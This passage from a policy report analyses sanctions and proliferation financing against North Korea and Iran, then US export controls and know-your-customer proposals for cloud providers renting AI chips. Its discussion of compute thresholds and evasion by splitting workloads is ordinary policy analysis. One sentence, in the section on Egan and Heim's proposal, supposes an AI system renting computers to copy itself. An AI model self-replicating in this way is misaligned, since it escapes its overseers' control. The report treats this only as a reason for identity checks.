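| 2011–2015 | FATF countermeasures; Bank of China closes accounts | February 2013 | First satellite reaches orbit |
| 2016–2017 | UN ban on correspondent relationships; wide trade bans | January and September 2016, September 2017 | First intercontinental missiles |
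| 2018–2025 | Same UN sanctions, weaker enforcement | None | Pause in 2018; solid-fuel intercontinental missiles from 2023 |

North Korea launched roughly 20 to 25 ballistic missiles a year in 2016 and 2017, none in 2018, and more than 60 in 2022. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 10 nuclear warheads in early 2016 and about 50 in early 2025. Both estimates are rough because they are based mainly on how much plutonium and enriched uranium the country may have made.

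The Security Council usually tightened sanctions on North Korea in response to a test, so tests and sanctions would have increased together even if each resolution had slowed the programme. Their joint increase therefore does not show that sanctions were useless. Measuring the effect of sanctions would require comparing North Korea's arsenal with the one it would have built without them, which nobody can observe.

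Scholars who have tried to judge this are mostly pessimistic. Peksen (2020), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Economic Sanction Effectiveness*, concludes that economic pressure has had no major effect on North Korea's nuclear programme, and Ryder, Ham and Park, in *Effect of Sanctions on the DPRK*, find little if any effect. Peksen argues that the government rewards the people it depends on and represses the rest, so hardship does not threaten its hold on power.

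The political scientist Stephan Haggard and the economist Marcus Noland studied North Korea's economy. Because the country publishes very few statistics, they reconstructed its trade from other countries' records. They found that the UN sanctions of 2006 had no visible effect on its trade with China and South Korea, its two largest partners at the time. Those sanctions were fairly narrow. The UN Security Council made them nearly comprehensive only in 2016 and 2017, according to the National Committee on North Korea.

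The later sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by almost 90% in 2018. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, Kim Jong Un asked the United States for relief from the parts of the 2016–2017 resolutions that affected the civilian economy. His request is good evidence that he felt economic pressure, but that pressure came largely from bans on selling coal, textiles and seafood rather than from financial measures. It is harder to tell whether sanctions caused the pause in testing. Kim had declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, so he may have stopped because he had the results he needed. He resumed missile tests after the talks failed, and he gave up no weapons.

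### How North Korean buyers adapted

John Park of Harvard and Jim Walsh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years interviewing defectors who had worked for North Korea's state trading companies, whose work included evading sanctions. They studied only whether sanctions kept weapons technology out of North Korea, not whether sanctions changed its policy. Their findings, presented in Brookings' *Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016), explain how a measure can raise costs without causing much delay.

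North Korean managers used to make day trips across the Chinese border. By the 2010s they were living in Chinese cities with their families, often with diplomatic status, and knew the market well. To get a foreign component, a manager hired a private Chinese company, which placed the order, arranged the financing and paid other Chinese firms to handle transport. The manager paid in bulk on delivery, perhaps with earnings from coal sales that North Korea had kept in China. No North Korean money moved before delivery, so the bank saw only a Chinese company paying a supplier.

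New sanctions made smuggling parts riskier, so middlemen charged more, and the higher fees attracted more capable companies. If the parts cost $2 million and the commission rises from 10% to 30%, the total price rises from $2.2 million to $2.6 million, or about 18%. A government that badly wants the parts may accept that increase in exchange for a more reliable supply.

The defectors Park and Walsh interviewed are not a random sample of procurement managers, and they describe the years before they left. The interviews also predate most of the near-comprehensive sanctions and the FATF's tougher text of October 2016. Park and Walsh show convincingly how procurement adapted, but they cannot say how much faster procurement would have been without sanctions.

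Collections of cases have a similar weakness. Jonathan Brewer, a former member of the UN's panel of experts on Iran, compiled known examples of proliferation financing for King's College London in 2017. The examples are useful for training bank staff, but they leave out purchases that buyers abandoned because no bank would take their money, and purchases that nobody detected. Counting the known cases therefore cannot show whether banks stop most procurement or very little.

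### How much of the weapons money comes from cyber theft?

Several governments have put North Korea's share of funding from cybercrime at 40 to 50%, but they were not all measuring the same thing.

| Source | Estimate | Share of what? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One UN member state, cited by the Panel of Experts in 2024 | About 50% | North Korea's foreign-currency income |
| Another member state, cited in the same report | 40% | Funding of its weapons of mass destruction |
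| A White House official, 2023 | About 50% | Foreign currency spent on parts for missiles |

The share of the weapons programmes that theft pays for depends heavily on how much of the stolen money reaches them and which costs are counted. Suppose hackers steal $1 billion in a year, brokers keep 40% of it, and the government spends 80% of the remaining $600 million, or $480 million, on weapons. That would cover 40% of the programmes' costs if they need $1.2 billion in foreign currency and nothing else is counted, but only 16% if soldiers, factories and local materials bring the total to $3 billion.

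None of these governments has published its method, and the FATF acknowledges that there is no agreed estimate of total proliferation funding. The thefts are much better documented. It is reasonable to believe that theft is one of the programme's main sources of foreign currency, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

The thefts may also show that financial measures raised costs, if North Korea turned to hacking because banks were closed to it. But the chance to steal $1.5 billion in a single attack would tempt even a government with normal access to banks. Whatever the motive, a theft that large could cover many inflated commissions.

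### Countries that never started

Iran and North Korea may be the wrong cases for judging whether sanctions work. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American sanctions work mainly on governments that expect them and decide against a weapons programme, and so never become well-known cases.

Suppose ten governments consider building a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on the United States for trade or protection, and drop the idea because they expect to lose it. The other two are isolated and go ahead, and they continue even after the United States sanctions them. Anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will count two failures and no successes, because of a selection effect that leaves out the eight cases where the threat worked.

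Miller tested the idea with statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American non-proliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote them into law. Since then, he finds, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way but have deterred dependent states from starting them. Julia MacDonald found his emphasis on US sanctions convincing in her review of his later book for ISSF, a forum on international security.

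His evidence is weaker on the role of finance. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence, and losing that protection may have worried them more than any economic penalty. His data also end before the Treasury began pressing foreign banks over Iran and before the FATF had any rule on proliferation financing. The threat of a FATF listing could deter a country that depends on international banking in the same way. But proliferation financing is rarely what decides a listing, so that threat is probably a small part of what deters such a country.

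### Why the FATF's effect is hard to isolate

Only Iran and North Korea have faced the FATF's countermeasures in connection with proliferation, and both were under UN and American sanctions at the same time. No similar country has faced the countermeasures alone, which makes their separate effect hard to measure. North Korea's entry on the FATF's list also largely repeats UN orders, so a bank that closed an account may have been obeying either the FATF or the UN.

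Even periods when only the FATF acted give little evidence of its effect, because other events also affected Iran's programme. The UN imposed no new sanctions on Iran between the FATF's call for countermeasures in February 2009 and June 2010. Natanz had 3,936 centrifuges enriching at the start of that period and the same number in May 2010, but Stuxnet was damaging the plant in those months, so the FATF's call may not explain the lack of growth. In February 2020 the FATF restored full countermeasures while American sanctions stayed broadly the same. Iran's stock of enriched uranium then grew much faster, but Iran had renounced the nuclear deal's limits a month earlier.

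The measures also depend on each other. Suppose a bank will refuse an Iranian front company only if it both has to find out who owns the company, as FATF standards require, and fears an American fine for serving it. Because the refusal requires both conditions, it makes no sense to attribute 30% of it to the FATF and 70% to the United States.

### What a credible test would need

Researchers could learn more by measuring procurement directly than by counting centrifuges or missile tests. They would need to know how much Iranian and North Korean buyers paid for particular goods and in commission, how long delivery took, and how many attempts failed. Some of this information is in court files, seized company records and interviews with former traders. Failed attempts are especially important because a study that left them out would cover only successful purchases.

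They would also need a comparison between countries. Countries adopt the FATF's rules at different times, so a study could track prices in each before and after adoption. Suppose North Korean agents pay a 10% commission in two countries. The first starts checking seriously who owns its companies, and the commission there rises to 25%. In the second it rises to 18%, because new UN sanctions have made the trade riskier everywhere. The ownership checks would then account for 7 points of the first country's 15-point rise, provided that commissions in the two countries would otherwise have risen equally.

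Even this comparison could mislead if buyers moved to the laxer country. Their extra business might raise commissions there and make the checks look less effective than they were. But if moving was easy, the programme as a whole would have lost very little, however large the effect in the stricter country. The study would therefore have to follow a network's purchases across borders.

Finally, researchers would have to show whether late deliveries slowed the weapons programme. A six-month wait for carbon fibre delays a centrifuge plant by six months only if the engineers have none in stock, can't use a substitute and have nothing else to finish first. Outsiders rarely know whether these conditions hold. Intelligence agencies and the IAEA sometimes do, but they seldom publish evidence detailed enough for anyone else to check.

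## What have cloud providers been asked to check?

Export controls on AI chips have a gap that controls on centrifuge parts do not, because a customer can use a chip without taking delivery of it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company can open an account with a cloud provider, a firm that rents out the computers in its data centres, and run its programs on the same chips over the internet. The company is then renting compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

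Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon cloud account, according to a tender document. The university used a Chinese intermediary to get access to servers with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which American firms could not ship to China without a licence. Amazon said that it complied with US law, which was probably true because the law restricted shipping the chips but did not clearly restrict renting them out.

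The university could not have trained a leading AI model for that money. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips would use up in under an hour and a half. Other customers rent far more. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that Chinese firms could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%.

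### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that compute providers check their customers as banks do. Providers would verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, keep records, watch for fraud and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. They would also have to refuse customers the government had named. The US Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the compute threshold as training methods improved.

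Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They reasoned that the United States permanently loses control of a chip once it is exported, and the owner can combine it with others, whereas a cloud provider can see how much a rented chip is used and cut off access at any moment. They also expected a ban to push Chinese firms towards their own chips or other countries' clouds, where American officials would learn nothing about them.

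The scheme was also meant to help the government identify developers whose work might be dangerous, a purpose unrelated to China. The developers of the most capable models need the most compute, so they would appear on a list of the largest customers. Egan and Heim also considered that an AI system trying to rent computers to copy itself would have trouble passing an identity check.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers secure their data centres against theft and attack, record how much computing power each customer uses, verify what customers tell regulators, and cut off customers who break the rules. How much a provider can verify depends on what it can see of a customer's activity.

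| What a regulator might ask | Can the provider answer? |
| --- | --- |
| Who pays for the account, and how much compute has it used? | Largely, from billing and account records |
| Is the customer training a large model or running a finished one? | Probably, from technical data on how the hardware is used |
| What data went into the model, and which safety tests did the developer run? | Not without access to the customer's code and data |

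The first answer is reliable only if the identity check behind it is, because the billing name may belong to a front company. The second depends on methods that providers were expected to develop but had not yet developed, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that customers might disguise their work.

Many leading AI developers own their data centres or have close partnerships with a large cloud company. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover a company's internal use too, because otherwise a developer could avoid them by not counting itself as a customer. But a company's reports on its own research division are a less independent check than its reports on outside customers.

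### What a very large training run looks like on a bill

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to identify the largest training runs. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour rather than counting operations, but they can convert chip-hours into operations.

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly what an H100 can do, and that the customer gets 40% of that in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the run needs:

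10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A customer renting 10,000 chips would need about 290 days. At the illustrative rate of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be about $139 million, so no provider would overlook the account.

The conversion is only approximate. If the customer gets 30% of the chips' peak performance instead of 40%, the same run takes about 93 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes about 56 million. The provider may not know which figure applies, and it can't tell from the bill alone whether 69 million chip-hours went into one training run, twenty smaller ones, or answering chatbot users' questions. A chip-hour threshold is therefore a good way to decide which customers to question, but poor proof that anyone has crossed the legal limit.

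A customer can also split the run among providers. If it uses three equally, each sees about 23 million chip-hours. Splitting a run is technically awkward because the chips must exchange data constantly, but a developer could do separate stages with different providers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to cooperate, and asked the government to explain how they could share information without breaking competition law.

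### The rule that Commerce proposed in January 2024

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024 for American providers of rented computing infrastructure and their foreign resellers. They would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and collect names, addresses, contact details, means of payment and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyber-attacks.

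Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, this one required an identity check however little computing a customer rented. A student in Lagos renting a small web server would have gone through the same check as a laboratory renting 10,000 chips. Providers would also have ended up questioning Americans, because they had to find out which customers were foreign.

BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and it does not appear to have done so since. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on large models. The identity check rested on an earlier order, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, so the Commerce Department could have gone ahead with that part.

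### The guidance of May 2025

In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips the Biden administration had issued in its last days. In guidance published at the same time, BIS warned that chip exporters and foreign cloud firms might need a licence if they knew that the chips would train models for companies based in China and that those models would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also listed warning signs, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the chips it has ordered.

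The guidance gave cloud firms a reason to ask questions, but it did not require them to identify all their customers, and few Chinese customers would volunteer that a model was for the army. Ordinary commercial renting of computing power continued. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, as data centres there served customers in China.

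BIS also began writing customer checks into chip licences. Under a rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026, a Chinese buyer can receive certain chips only if it uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it also covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

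### The rule of November 2026

BIS went much further with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that for nearly twenty years BIS had not treated renting out computing power as an export. The new rule works around that position by regulating the chips according to who will use them.

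Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If a foreign data centre takes on such a customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs the licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres that already had such customers 90 days to obtain one, until 17 February 2027. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what people see on shopping sites and social media, are exempt.

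"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's maximum speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100s. With the same assumptions as before, 750 chips would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, so the rule covers customers far too small to train one of the largest models. It is also easier to apply than a threshold based on total operations, because an operator knows how many chips it has promised a customer before the customer runs anything, while operations add up over months.

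Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, rents 600 H100s to a Chinese software company and 300 to a start-up in Singapore. The first contract alone is below the threshold. But the start-up is using its chips to train a model for the same Chinese company, and the rule also counts compute supplied indirectly. Together the 900 chips come to about 14.4 million units, so the operator needs a licence. It will realise this only if it asks the start-up whom the model is for.

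The seller of the chips has to check as well. It should keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own any of those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre's refusal to answer is a warning sign that the seller must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it more strongly, warning sellers that BIS will presume they know of a prohibited use.

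BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. That may explain why it resembles financial sanctions, which also consider indirect ownership and put pressure on foreign firms through something they need from America. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. It now requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although buyers headquartered in America are exempt if they report on what they receive.

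Customers can still get round the rule in at least two ways. First, the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and share work, so a Chinese company could stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could easily run copies of a finished one. Second, the rule covers only chips that are being exported or are already abroad, so a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia seems to remain outside it. The new rule would not have stopped Shenzhen University from using Amazon's servers, because its purchase was far too small to reach the threshold and the servers may have been in America.

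BIS claims that renting compute to Chinese companies was already illegal under an October 2023 rule, which restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past business "contestable". The objection is strong, because the 2023 text does not mention rented compute and data centres in Southeast Asia served Chinese customers openly for years. If BIS penalised them for it, other operators would start refusing business whose legality is merely uncertain.

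### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled goods, require licences for it and punish violations. BIS could then regulate remote access to data centres in Virginia as well as Johor. The bill itself would not require providers to check anyone, because BIS would first have to write rules under it.

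The Senate's version differs mainly in the services it covers. In the narrowest kind of cloud service, the customer rents bare machines. In the second, the provider manages the machines and the customer brings only its data and model. In the third, the customer uses finished software, such as a chatbot.

The Senate text covers only the first, so a Chinese developer could avoid it by training on a managed service. IAPS recommends covering managed services too. The House text seems to reach all three, which could let BIS control who may use American AI models as well as American chips. That is a much larger power than lawmakers need to close the gap for rented chips.

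The bill was waiting in the Senate in mid-November 2026. By then Congress had a new reason to act, because US authorities suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips, of helping to move chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Nvidia's chief executive resigned that month over a scandal connected with the company. Lawmakers were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes, according to Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China*. A Republican Senate aide warned that there was little time. If the bill isn't law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again.

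### What providers do now, and what they object to

Large providers already check some things for their own reasons. They verify payment details to prevent fraud, screen customers against US sanctions lists, and usually require new customers to ask before renting many advanced chips. In 2023 Microsoft went further and proposed know-your-customer duties for AI. But a big, well-staffed company can meet such duties more easily than its smaller rivals, so Microsoft's support is weak evidence of what the duties would cost the industry. The large providers publish little about how they find out who is behind a reseller or a shell company, and the account in the Shenzhen case came through an intermediary.

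Providers may also be unsure what they are allowed to report. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let them report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Banks, by contrast, have to file such reports.

The complaint about cost is most convincing where operators must look beyond their own customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that existing contracts may give an operator no right to ask who its customers' customers are. The operator would then have to renegotiate those contracts within the 90 days or risk unknowingly supplying a restricted company.

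Privacy was a serious objection to the January 2024 proposal, which would have required identity checks on small accounts. It is a weaker objection to a scheme for customers who use hundreds of chips, because most of them are companies, and weaker still if the provider uses only the billing records it already has. The objection becomes serious again if regulators want to know what a customer is training, because a developer's code and data are its main trade secrets.

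The providers' largest potential loss is foreign business. If Chinese firms rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, they would spend nearly $12 billion a year at $2 an hour for each chip, around the clock. Nvidia, which sells chips to the data centres, lobbied against the November rule and argued that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but Egan and Heim had the same worry about a blanket ban. Heim and colleagues added that foreign governments might hesitate to buy from American clouds that report to Washington.

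BIS will consider licence applications under the November rule case by case, so the rule is not quite a ban. If BIS grants many licences, American officials will learn who rents the chips and can attach conditions. If it refuses nearly all of them, Chinese customers will have to look for data centres that use no American technology, or for operators who do not ask who their customers are.

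## Could cloud providers do for computing power what banks do for money?

Cloud providers could probably report heavy users of computing power to governments about as well as banks report suspicious payments, but they would find it harder than banks do to shut anyone out. Banks became effective gatekeepers (private firms that must check customers and refuse or report some of them) because several conditions held at once, and only some of these hold for computing power.

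### How few gatekeepers are there?

The world has thousands of banks, but most dollar payments between countries pass through a small number of correspondent banks in New York, so the US Treasury could reach the rest through them. Heim and colleagues point out that there are far fewer providers that can supply the compute for a leading AI model than there are banks. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority had AI chips.

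The number of providers needed as gatekeepers grows quickly if smaller customers also have to be checked. The new US rule applies to customers using about 750 or more H100 chips. With cooling, 750 H100s draw roughly 1 megawatt, so a data centre of about that size could serve such a customer.

American officials also have less leverage over a data centre than over a bank. A bank in Frankfurt relies on banks in New York for almost every dollar payment, while a data centre in Johor needs an American chipmaker only when it buys chips, which it can then run for years. The United States can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but this matters less to an operator who has no plans to expand.

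### What can a provider see?

Banks see who is paying whom and how much, but they seldom see the goods being bought. Because cloud providers bill for chip-hours, they measure the computing power that regulators care about.

A cloud provider may also be able to distinguish training from everyday use without reading the customer's code. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) describes the likely signs. During training, thousands of chips exchange data with one another and send little outside the cluster. A finished model sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and its traffic may dip at night. These signs will change with training methods. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model learns partly from its own attempts at tasks, so training already involves some question answering. A customer can also disguise a training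 run, though this usually makes it less efficient.

A cloud provider is no better than a bank at judging a customer's purpose. The number of chip-hours a customer uses doesn't show whether a chemistry model is meant for medicines or nerve agents. A shell company can also deceive a cloud provider as easily as a bank, and banks have had decades more practice at looking for the owners behind such companies.

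### Is there an agreed list or threshold?

The Security Council gave banks a list of names that every UN member had to accept, at least until the dispute over snapback. There is no such list of dangerous AI developers. A provider that rents chips to a UN-listed North Korean company probably already breaches the ban on making economic resources available to it. But American officials are mainly concerned about Chinese companies, and China would veto any attempt to list them. The US Entity List names some of these companies, but it has force only under American law.

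A compute threshold does not single out any country, so rival governments might find it easier to accept. However, it becomes outdated as training methods improve. A high threshold also misses some dangerous work, because, as Egan and Heim note, certain models relevant to chemical weapons need little compute.

### Do penalties outweigh the lost business?

From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce American banks' reporting duties, and the banks mostly ignored them. Egan and Heim report that a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports and to more evasion by customers.

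A large cloud customer is worth much more to its provider than a typical correspondent account is to a bank. At $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips bring in about $175 million a year. If the provider keeps 30% of that as profit and has a 5% chance of being caught serving a prohibited customer, the penalty must exceed $1 billion to make refusing the customer more profitable. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for about $1.1 billion of unlicensed sales to the Chinese company Huawei, then the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in BIS's history. Fines on that scale might not be enough. The threat of losing access to new chips would probably deter providers more, as the threat of losing access to dollar clearing in New York did with banks.

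### Do foreign firms face the same duty, and does exclusion hurt?

The FATF extended similar duties to banks in about 200 jurisdictions, although most countries carry out the proliferation-financing rules badly. Even American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers in spring 2026, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology. The November rule applies to foreign data centres that use American chips, but a Chinese provider with Chinese chips is subject only to its own government's rules.

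Heim and Egan expect that data-protection laws and the need for nearby servers will keep some customers from moving to laxer countries. Nearby servers matter when a model has to answer users quickly, but much less for training, which can take place far from any user.

A trader cut off from every bank still has cash, barter and expensive brokers. Losing access to rented American chips would also hurt Chinese developers. If the reports that IAPS cites are right, rented chips make up over a third of China's advanced AI compute. But those developers would still have the chips they own and the ones China makes. A weapons laboratory that uses small specialised models may not need to rent any.

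### Reporting a customer or cutting it off

Banks have separate duties to report suspicious payments and to freeze the assets of listed parties. Heim and Egan would start cloud controls mainly with reporting. Providers would check their largest customers, refuse those on the Entity List, and tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts might show that developers were splitting up a training run, or renting compute for minor tasks to free their own chips for training. The government could then tighten the rules quickly.

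Cutting off a cloud account also achieves less than freezing a bank account, which keeps the money in the bank. A developer normally saves copies of a model during training, so if the provider closes the account on day 200 of a 290-day run, the developer may be able to continue elsewhere from the last copy. Refusal therefore works best before a run starts. Records remain useful afterwards, for instance if investigators need to learn who trained a model that caused harm.

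The two aims can conflict. A customer who expects a refusal will go to another provider or hide behind a front company, and the original provider will then have nothing to report.

### A FATF for compute

Egan and Heim proposed an intergovernmental body for compute controls, modelled on the FATF, that would share information about risks and align standards. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also names the FATF as one model for a possible governance organisation.

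*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a fuller design, in which governments would set up an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions rather than companies. National regulators would still license and inspect the companies, so a country would not have to open its leading laboratories to foreign inspectors.

| | FATF | Proposed International AI Organization |
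| --- | --- | --- |
| Standards | Forty Recommendations on financial crime | Minimum rules for data centres, AI companies and their regulators |
| Review | Laws, and how well they work | The same |
| Status of a country before review | Unlisted | Uncertified |
| Consequence of failure | Closer checks or countermeasures | Loss of AI-related exports to members, and possibly of chip imports |
| Who applies it | Governments, which choose their own countermeasures | Member governments, perhaps as a condition of their own certificates |

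Making enforcement a condition of certification is the cleverest part of the design. A government that kept selling chips to uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate, so it would have less reason to leave enforcement to others. In a milder version of this approach, the US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't.

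The import ban would be much harder to apply than the chip controls. It would cover goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, but a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a car whether its designers used such AI. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

The FATF needs consensus to list a country, so a few friendly governments can protect a country from listing, as they have protected Russia. If the new organisation needed consensus to certify a country, a few hostile governments could instead keep it out. China might block Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted votes and permanent seats as alternatives, and suggest that a small group of countries may have to start without the rest, as the FATF's founders did.

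In an article for Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argued that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable facilities and tests that others could verify, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. She is right about the companies, but a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is also an identifiable facility. The comparison with finance is also weaker because few governments want to attract money launderers, while many want to attract AI companies. Heim and colleagues warn that some may use light regulation to win investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

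*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the FATF model a narrower role. It rates customer checks and cloud usage data as strong fits for domestic regulation and suggests that a FATF-like process could align countries' rules without a treaty.

Other proposals borrow only parts of the FATF. The Responsible AI Institute recommends it as a model for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. The institute particularly likes the FATF's regional bodies but doubts that the grey list and blacklist would transfer easily.

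The American think tank SCSP wants peer review of national regulators, with companies as well as states voting on the rules. Together, states would have twice as many votes as the other members, and each state's share would depend on how many leading developers it hosts. If six of ten such developers were American, the United States would hold 40% of all votes. The six companies would hold another 20% if the ten developers shared the non-state votes equally. This voting system would prevent deadlock, but China would have little reason to join.

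Peer review would also need evidence of what regulators do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries in tiers, partly on cross-border enforcement. It judges participation in international bodies from sources such as membership lists and joint statements. These documents can show what a government has signed, but assessors would have to visit regulators and providers to find out whether the checks work.

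In 2026, American policymakers were considering a different model from financial regulation. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report that in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI standards body based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Unlike the FATF, which cannot discipline banks directly, such a body could discipline American companies, but it would have no process for judging other countries.

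### Objections and replies

A developer that owns its data centres has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and operating licences that depend on compliance. These measures could work, but they are ordinary regulation of the developer, with no role for an independent gatekeeper.

A government that has enough chips in its own data centres can use them without an outside provider, whereas Iran's government controls its own central bank but still needs foreign banks to buy parts abroad. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme and hope that civilian rules will serve as a testing ground. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defence and national security also recur in the laws of the jurisdictions it covers. Against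 a state weapons programme, controls on chip sales therefore matter more than checks by cloud providers.

Heim and colleagues propose limiting sales of advanced chips to countries that supervise their cloud providers. This would give other countries a reason to supervise theirs for as long as the United States and its allies make the best chips. It could also reduce American chipmakers' sales and encourage other countries to develop substitutes. Countries including India, Japan and the United Kingdom have explored building more of their own computing power, which may reduce their interest in common rules.

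Bank customers have long broken up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, and AI developers could similarly split workloads across cloud providers. Heim and colleagues reply that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last. With a threshold just above existing models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten providers. This argument holds for the largest models, but a developer whose run is slightly over the limit needs only two providers. Providers could catch some of these customers by comparing encrypted lists that reveal only the names they have in common, but this fails if the customer uses a different front company with each provider.

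Defenders of customer checks, including in Issues in Science and Technology, say providers would share customers' identities with the government but not the content of their work. Even so, foreign customers may distrust the government that receives the reports. European judges have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that, when a customer's government is an American ally, the provider report to that government, which could then pass on some information. China would hardly accept the same arrangement in reverse, and the United States would probably not trust reports from Beijing.

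The FATF wrote its first Recommendations in 1990 without a Security Council mandate, and its grey list still doesn't depend on the Council. A similar body for computing power could copy the FATF's standards, peer review and lists without a mandate too. But it could not copy Recommendation 7, which depends on the Council's lists. Without such lists, each government would have to decide which customers to exclude, and companies turned away in one country could try another.

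### Whom would providers drop first?

Banks dropped lawful customers when the cost of checks and the fear of penalties outweighed the modest fees those customers paid. Cloud providers would have the same incentive to drop small customers, but not very large ones. Suppose a provider keeps 30% of each bill as profit, spends $20,000 a year checking each customer with foreign ties, and would pay $100 million for a serious violation.

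| | University group renting 4 chips | AI company with unclear owners renting 5,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly bill at $2 per chip-hour | $70,000 | $87.6 million |
| Profit before checks | $21,000 | $26.3 million |
| Cost of checks | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly chance of the penalty | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected penalty | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Expected yearly profit | **−$9,000** | **$25.3 million** |

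The provider drops the university group and keeps the company, although the company is a hundred times as likely to bring a penalty.

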